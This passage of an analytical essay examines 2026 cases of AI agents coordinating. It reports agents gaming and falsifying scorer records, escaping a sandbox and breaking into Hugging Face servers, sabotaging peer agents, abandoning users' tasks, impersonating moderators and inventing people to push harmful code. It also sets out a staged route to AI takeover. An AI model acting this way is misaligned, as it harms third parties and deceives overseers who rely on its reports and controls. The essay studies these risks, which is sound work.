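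Similarity also caused other problems. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity all tried to get their own jobs through by asking repeatedly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and did not know about the others. The copies soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, whereas 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

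In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in, which was reassuring. But in several runs the Mythos 5 agents made peace by holding a contest to decide which language should win, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

The set-up makes some conflict almost unavoidable, and Anthropic tested only its own models. However, it based the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real use, and the large differences between models show that the scenario alone did not determine how the conflict ended. The result matters for the swarm argument because identical training did not give the copies a shared goal. Different instructions were enough to make them work against each other, at least until they communicated.

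Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A conspiracy that depended on pooling scattered information would have the same weakness, though it would be less serious with the strongest model.

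### Teams that people arrange

Groups do much better when people give them a job that divides easily. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read. The agents all had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on assigned parts of the code.

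The coordinated group, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The separate agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to search. In that core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. They found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, so the group was useful even where it was no more efficient.

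The agents decided for themselves where to look, built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. This is real division of labour, and it improved with better models, since a similar group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. But people supplied the goal, the forum and the judge. An agent that missed a flaw also did not spoil anyone else's work. In the fantasy game, where every part depended on others, agents with the same freedom left behind a lot of abandoned code.

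Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to overtake agents that search separately. If it is right, the clumsiness of large groups of agents is not a reliable protection for people.

### How long would an aim have to last?

Each of these experiments begins when researchers give agents a task and ends when the program stops. The results can show how models tend to behave and which conditions make that behaviour more likely, but not that a group has an aim of its own that would outlast the task. An agent that saves a partner during one file-clearing job may do nothing for it in the next, and a cartel that holds for a simulated year may exist only because the instructions reward profit.

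Failing to find a lasting aim would not prove that none exists. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic but did not measure whether the models recognised them as tests. The cases in which agents organised themselves outside designed experiments avoid some of this difficulty, but they have no control group.

A better experiment would follow the same agents through a series of unrelated tasks. Researchers could erase the agents' messages, replace some members and reward the rest for dropping an earlier plan, then see whether the group returned to that plan.

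## Cases of AI agents organising themselves in 2026

### Moltbook

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but its rules allowed only agents to post. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in nine days. Within three to five days, the agents developed forms of government, economies and organised religion. Friendly sentiment towards people outweighed hostile sentiment by 21 to 1. Screenshots that seemed to show conscious machines made headlines in several countries.

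Much of this was less spontaneous than it looked. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, according to Fortune (2026). The site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person running a script, and people could post in an agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined six viral phenomena and found that none clearly began with an agent acting on its own. Three were traced to accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human intervention, one showed mixed patterns, and two came from accounts that had posted too little to classify. Some of the most famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

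AI models wrote most of the text. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, classed 87.3% of the small sample in *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* as AI-generated, although the human posts attracted a disproportionate share of the discussion. But an agent's owner may have told it what to write, and this figure doesn't measure how much of the content people prompted. One analysis of Moltbook's first three days, cited in *The Moltbook Illusion*, called the question of who wrote what "fundamentally ambiguous".

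### Notes between agents in training

A few months later, agents at OpenAI began writing to one another through an internal service that they used to fetch software. Nobody had meant them to communicate there. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists this as the first message. On 13 May, other agents found notes like it and began adding their own.

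The agents' tasks had given them a reason to look for help. Four days before the first note, OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents when the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, attempted to get online through the software service, and accidentally left a file there.

The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents had used information from it to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. These were among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity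 to the test and its message board. However, the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' access and replaced the service with a new copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

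### The message board of 8 July

The tests that resumed included ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards switched off.

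The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded on 8 July that it could not complete its task by the intended route. The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same software service, and that evening it left a message there asking for ideas.

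Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A smaller board had existed for about five hours, but the founder of the new one did not know about it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted them by their wording:

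| Type | Number sent, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

OpenAI first described the boards publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, based on accounts of that talk, that the model had created the other agents itself. The later reports show that OpenAI had started the agents on separate tasks and that they found one another.

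Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would review the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the activity on the board between 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face was therefore an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI did not use.

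### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task as the founder discovered the board. It had a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer also named itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI has redacted, and became the main coordinator. It reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything".

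The coordinator went on to send hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It divided the work into three projects: making the tasks easier, interfering with the scoring, and falsifying the records of what agents had done. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. But the coordinator did not control the group. Many agents had started on these projects before it assigned anything, and other agents later led the attack on Hugging Face.

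Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent received permission to go ahead on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A third agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The delaying agent appears to have complied.

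One early volunteer agreed to a test that might crash the computer it was running on. It said it would report back but never did, and its record ends just after the test. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents' messages became more worried, and the agents finally warned everyone not to repeat the test.

These agents often wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and many shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. But the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many volunteers had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. They called this being "poisoned". One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment backed out when its own turn came, because it decided that the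 risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the group.

The board had no moderator, but agents developed rules for using it. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed action, and "owner" to mark who was responsible for a piece of work. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

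At other times the rules failed. An agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten the team's work despite its HOLD, suspected carelessness or malice, and rushed to change it back. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the system and sent 429 signed messages that day, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

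New habits spread by imitation. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Nobody wrote to the first, but other agents copied the second, and one of the copies eventually held 124 entries.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scoring. On 9 July the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone could get access. The next day an agent posted working login details for Hugging Face accounts. Early on 11 July the same agent got one of the company's servers to reveal internal data, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. The agents got out of OpenAI's isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting software flaws and using login details that people had left exposed online.

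By that afternoon, an agent could run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. The agents split up the work, with several coordinating the rest. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code collections. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues put the total at roughly 700.

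The attack slowed at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including those coordinating it, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unidentified outside process probably shut them down. The board's main coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ExploitGym tasks, but seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

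Nobody at OpenAI knew yet that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent" had broken in, but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs, according to Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*.

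Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. An alarm that day led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day the company had linked the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. It shut down 311 parts of the service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It told the public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack.

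### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get passing scores. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, but this could not work for many tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

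Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
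| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, so the small differences mean little. But most agents clearly expected the attack to help them get past the scorer.

They also knew that it was not part of their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one reasoned. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent declined to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. A search of all the transcripts, which record what agents did and reasoned, found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people. None did, because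 they thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it.

At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain results an agent had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. Evidence that they tried to deceive people was much rarer and weaker, although one agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description.

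### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, many extremely long, as well as the contents of the main message board. They had based an earlier draft on about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity. To check that the final set was nearly complete, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for 99 of the messages, which suggests that few agents were missing.

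Nobody could read this much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the attackers seem more impressive, better coordinated or more innocent in their motives than they were. The investigators also cannot rule out that the analysing agents lied.

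OpenAI set the period under investigation, and almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the first notes in May, the break-ins at OpenAI after 13 July, the company's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out.

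METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes two critics of the arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. These criticisms mainly concern what the investigators did not get to examine, and much of what they found is unflattering to OpenAI.

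### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. It had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. OpenAI normally gives its models an official tool for working together, and it believes they generalised from this and learned to improvise channels when they lacked it. Part of the main model's training had also taken place while the earlier message board was in use.

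Training sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive score, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had increasingly explored computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

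OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work on their task. The company had given some agents far more time to reason than its public products allow, to measure the most they could do. It had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In tests after the incident, giving agents the instructions and software from its public products reduced attempts to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both claims rest on the company's own tests, which it ran when it already knew what had happened.

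The two reports, published on the same day, are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the records that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

### Messages on public wikis

On 4 September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been communicating on the public internet. They had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that anyone could edit. OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not to write on it (Import AI, 2026). The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). In June their activity rose sharply, and they began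 to address one another and pool answers.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, since one agent could use several. The agents shared test answers and ways round their restrictions, and discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators. Three posts used the word "swarm" for the group. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent told the others where to find a backup page.

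The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the activity and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story, and did not say when it had found out. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

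Other researchers soon found more sites that the agents had reached. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also used other people's exposed access keys to download public crime figures from an FBI website.

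The researchers believe that these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could read the attackers' reasoning, whereas the wiki researchers had to infer what the agents had done and why from the messages alone.

### A case outside OpenAI

Agents running on another company's model also left messages for one another. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

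One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused.

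Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to get online. It had also switched off safety filters, and mistakes in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI found no resulting harm and does not yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

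## What the 2026 cases say about a takeover

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents found one another, divided up work and broke into another company's computers, but people disagree about what this implies. Some think the agents showed much of what an AI takeover would require, while others think this was a badly secured test that commentators have dramatised.

### From a message board to a takeover

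Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most detailed version of the alarmed view within days of their report. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

She was comparing it with the reward hacking known six months earlier. Typically, a single agent edited the tests its code had to pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted many of them. They looked for general ways to defeat the scoring and to hide that they had done so. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

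She thinks agents changed in four respects: how many were involved, how much they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how deceptive they were. Another jump of this size, she argues, could make agents try very hard to keep a rogue deployment running inside an AI company. The route from there to a takeover would be:

1. Agents establish a hidden deployment on the company's own computers.
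2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might reveal it.
3. The company develops more capable models, and the hidden agents draw these into the group and try to align them with its interests.
4. Staff hand over more and more work to the models, until the swarm controls the company and the development of later AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, which lets the swarm seize hard power, meaning the power to compel people by force.

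For most of this route, the swarm would not need to maintain itself, because the company would keep paying for its chips and electricity.

Cotra estimates that in six months the best agents will probably be able to take the first step, the hidden deployment. She calls the rest of the route plausible and gives no date for it. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, and on 30 August she expanded the passage in response to questions.

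The "50%" is also easy to misread. It is an impression of distance, not a probability, and nobody has a scale on which to measure it. The closest events of 2026 are all near the start of her route:

| Stage | Closest event in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden deployment | Agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster between 13 and 19 July | Evidence that they left anything running there |
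| Weakened monitoring | Agents made their records show one command while they ran another | Falsification beyond small, obvious tests |
| Recruitment of later models | A later group found the July message board and adopted its system of signed messages | Evidence of an attempt to change a new model's goals |
| Control of the company | None | Everything |
| Hard power | None | Everything |

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote a widely read essay on the incident, points out that the public evidence does not rule out a hidden deployment at OpenAI. The agents might even have copied out the files containing their own model. Patel doubts that they did because, as quoted in Platformer, "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is a weak reason, since a hidden deployment that stayed quiet would cause no visible damage. Still, being unable to rule out a hidden deployment is not evidence that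 there was one. The outside investigators could not settle the question, because the period they examined ended on 13 July.

The agents' known aims fit the early stages of Cotra's route better than the later ones. They wanted passing scores, and lasting access to the computers that run and score the tests would help them get those, so they could want a hidden deployment without having a new goal. But wanting a passing score gives an agent little reason to seek control of a government. For the later stages, the swarm would need an aim that lasts beyond any particular test.

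Cotra also thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. This is a guess, because the agents weren't trying to do that. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, where anyone with access could read their plans. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one of them reasoned. As long as agents mistakenly think their thoughts might not be logged, people have a good chance of catching them.

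### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In its central forecast, he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller.

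Amodei wants AI companies to limit how fast their models improve, perhaps eventually through agreements among companies and governments. He committed Anthropic to only the first of his plan's three parts, giving outside safety evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. This did not require Anthropic to slow its own training. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators similar access.

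In the essay, Amodei calls the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective", but "fanatically" goes too far. Some agents did help the group when they had nothing to gain. To learn how the scoring worked, they set up what Wijk and colleagues call trip-wires, scripts that would send a message to the board when the scorer read an agent's flag, after that agent had finished. One reasoned that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and added the trip-wire anyway. However, many of the volunteers for risky experiments thought they had already failed, and the agent that invented the trip-wire removed its own to protect its score.

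Security specialists interviewed by Axios for Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, disagreed about the forecast. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also wanted to know what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and objected to forecasts that skip the steps between a concept and reality. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said swarms could already do many billions of dollars' worth of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said thousands of agents would not need to make perfect decisions to cause serious disruption.

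These views are compatible, because an attacker can do damage worldwide without controlling every network. In May, according to a Reuters report cited by Franzen, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a shared repository from which programmers download code, and researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there. Amodei's estimate of the damage is therefore easier to defend than his phrase "the entire internet".

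Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, makes a more practical objection. He told Sabin that with an AI swarm there is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its controller little to run, but an AI swarm also needs a model and a lot of computing power. If a company runs the model, it can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If the attackers run a freely available model themselves, they have to pay for the computing.

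The July attack on Hugging Face supports him. The agents' model ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded after most of the agents stopped at once. However, agents on a few powerful servers could direct many ordinary computers, so a swarm would not need a copy of the model on every machine it hijacked. And in Cotra's scenario, the swarm is inside the company that is supposed to control it. OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any point during the attack, but it did not know they were attacking anyone.

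### Loops, stories and loaded words

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks much of the alarm comes from describing ordinary software as if it were a creature. His *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* describes an agent as just a program running in a loop. At first he explained the swarm as only a way of keeping prompts short. A long record of earlier steps can lead a model to make mistakes, so the program may give part of a job to a second loop with a fresh prompt, and that loop may start others.

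This describes many coding tools well, but not what happened in July, as his readers pointed out. On 1 September Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops, few if any of them started by another loop. He had originally called the messages between loops the most unexpected part of the incident, but now noted that they might be "somewhat expected" because the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation.

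The correction rules out his first explanation of the coordination but doesn't affect his arguments about the agents' words. A model's chain of thought can be a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Studies also suggest that models are more likely to echo stories about AI getting out of control when a prompt mentions that they are AI. When an agent writes "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not" and then carries on, it may be reproducing a familiar scene from such stories.

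This is a good reason to be careful about inferring the agents' motives, but a much weaker reason to dismiss their actions. The messages, the stolen login details and the commands on other people's servers are real, whatever produced the reasoning. Hugging Face discovered the break-in from its own systems, without seeing any chain of thought. Newport also compares a long-running agent to a game of telephone that garbles the original goal. One of his readers replied that the agents had pursued a few technical goals intelligently and persistently, which fits the record better. Even the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer came from a technical paper rather than science fiction.

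An inaccurate chain of thought can also affect what happens next, as the writer Venkatesh Rao argues in an essay he produced with the help of AI. He compares an agent's text to a mathematician's scratch paper. The agent reads its own notes before it acts, and on a message board other agents read them too.

Rao gives an example from OpenAI's report, in which an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and harmful. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and proceeded, although the other agent had no authority to approve anything. The first agent may have been about to go ahead anyway. To find out, Rao suggests changing the text, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Outsiders cannot do this with the main model, which OpenAI no longer runs.

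Rao thinks agents and people made the same mistake. Each noticed something real and imagined the rest, which he calls the Mitty effect, after James Thurber's daydreaming character. The agents read about a scorer and built an elaborate theory about "poisoned" agents. Patel saw short-lived agents leaving notes for later ones and wrote about the rise and fall of civilisations, comparing one coordinator to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great.

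Parmy Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg, objects to the same essay in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. She argues that words such as "civilization" and "conspiracy" lead readers to assume motives and a society before anyone has shown that either exists. Such words also draw attention away from the people at OpenAI who failed to act on warning signs. A virus also interacts with the body in complicated ways, but nobody needs to give it a personality to explain an infection. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention "when a behavior is difficult to make sense of without these concepts".

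This language is useful when it makes a testable prediction. Saying that the agents believed a scorer would read their records predicts that, without this belief, most of them would have submitted their flags and stopped. An experiment could show this to be false. Saying that they were frustrated or brave adds no such prediction. Olson is right to reject words like these, but she also rejects "wanted", and without some such word it is hard to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

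Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still finds it worrying that agents on the German wiki impersonated an administrator. Their account name used a Cyrillic letter in place of the nearly identical Latin "e". The researchers who found the account do not know why the agents did this. But a look-alike name can mislead a person, so not all of the deception in 2026 was aimed at an automated scorer.

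### Does it matter whether the agents meant it?

Whether the agents experienced anything made no difference to Hugging Face, which had to remove the same intruders either way. It also makes no difference to the argument about a takeover, since no step in that argument requires consciousness.

However, it matters a lot whether the agents had a stable goal, because agents that are only playing a role until the next prompt cannot follow a plan through years of upgrades. Rao separates three abilities that people often confuse. He thinks the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the agents' aim came from their tasks. It was easy to share because so many of them had the same problem.

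The message board complicates this slightly, because it let projects continue after the agents that started them had stopped. A group could therefore pursue an aim for longer than any one member could. But all of these agents were taking the same kind of test, and nobody knows whether the group would have kept working together after the tests ended.

Newport's readers also argued about whether OpenAI's training makes the incident less worrying. One asked why anyone would call the collaboration "emergent" when OpenAI had designed the model to collaborate. Another replied that delegating to helpers is not new, but that in this case hundreds of agents with separate tasks had organised themselves without a manager.

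The training makes the incident easier to explain without supposing that machines feel a natural solidarity with one another, and OpenAI can change how it trains its agents. But the training also makes similar incidents more likely. Companies train agents to persist and collaborate because customers want them to finish large jobs, so other developers have the same reason to do it. Because the agents also used these skills where nobody had intended them to, a developer that trains for teamwork must now also teach its agents when not to team up, which is harder to specify and test.

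It is not known how much of the behaviour came from this training. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 left messages for other agents in the British tests, so the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's research model.

### A badly secured test

According to Rao's summary, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that the skill of an attack can only be judged against the defences it faced. OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards on poorly isolated computers, and monitored them poorly. The agents used familiar methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords and excessive access rights. In Khlaaf's view, calling AI "rogue" obscures the difference between an autonomous system and one given a badly specified task in a badly secured environment.

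This explains how the agents got out, and suggests that much of the remedy is ordinary and available now. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because in six months agents will be much more capable and, if their motives are unchanged, will look just as hard for holes. She may be underestimating the defenders, who can use more capable agents to find the holes first. But safeguards that work well for one agent may not be enough for thousands. OpenAI found that its normal product settings cut attempts to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. As a rough calculation, a hundredfold cut would reduce the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. That is too few for an effective swarm, but even one agent may be enough for a break-in.

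Bad security does not explain why the agents organised themselves once they could communicate. To study this separately from the escape, Rao proposes fixing all the security mistakes, giving a large number of agents difficult separate tasks and a safe shared place to write, and seeing whether they organise again. If they do, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". Researchers could also tell some agents that the others are competitors, or let agents share a memory without sending messages. The British tests come closest to such an experiment so far. One agent in those tests offered to collaborate with others although it had no need to escape, but the tests covered a single challenge, and only a few agents left messages.

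The organisation also achieved less than its size suggests, which is another reason for doubt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses Cotra's and Patel's accounts in *Import AI 471* (2026). In a passage that Platformer quotes, he worries that AI systems are "better at coordinating than humans" as well as much faster. The July agents were fast, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone. But the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period they studied, and the researchers could not tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. Over a thousand agents accepted or worked around a theory that any one of them could have disproved by submitting its flag. Such a failure would weaken a conspiracy, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

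### The cases and the four steps

The 2026 cases strongly support one step of the extinction claim, that AI systems can coordinate without anyone telling them to. Before July, the evidence came mainly from games and from teams of agents that people had set up. In a newer case, agents coordinated even though their developer had tried to keep them apart.

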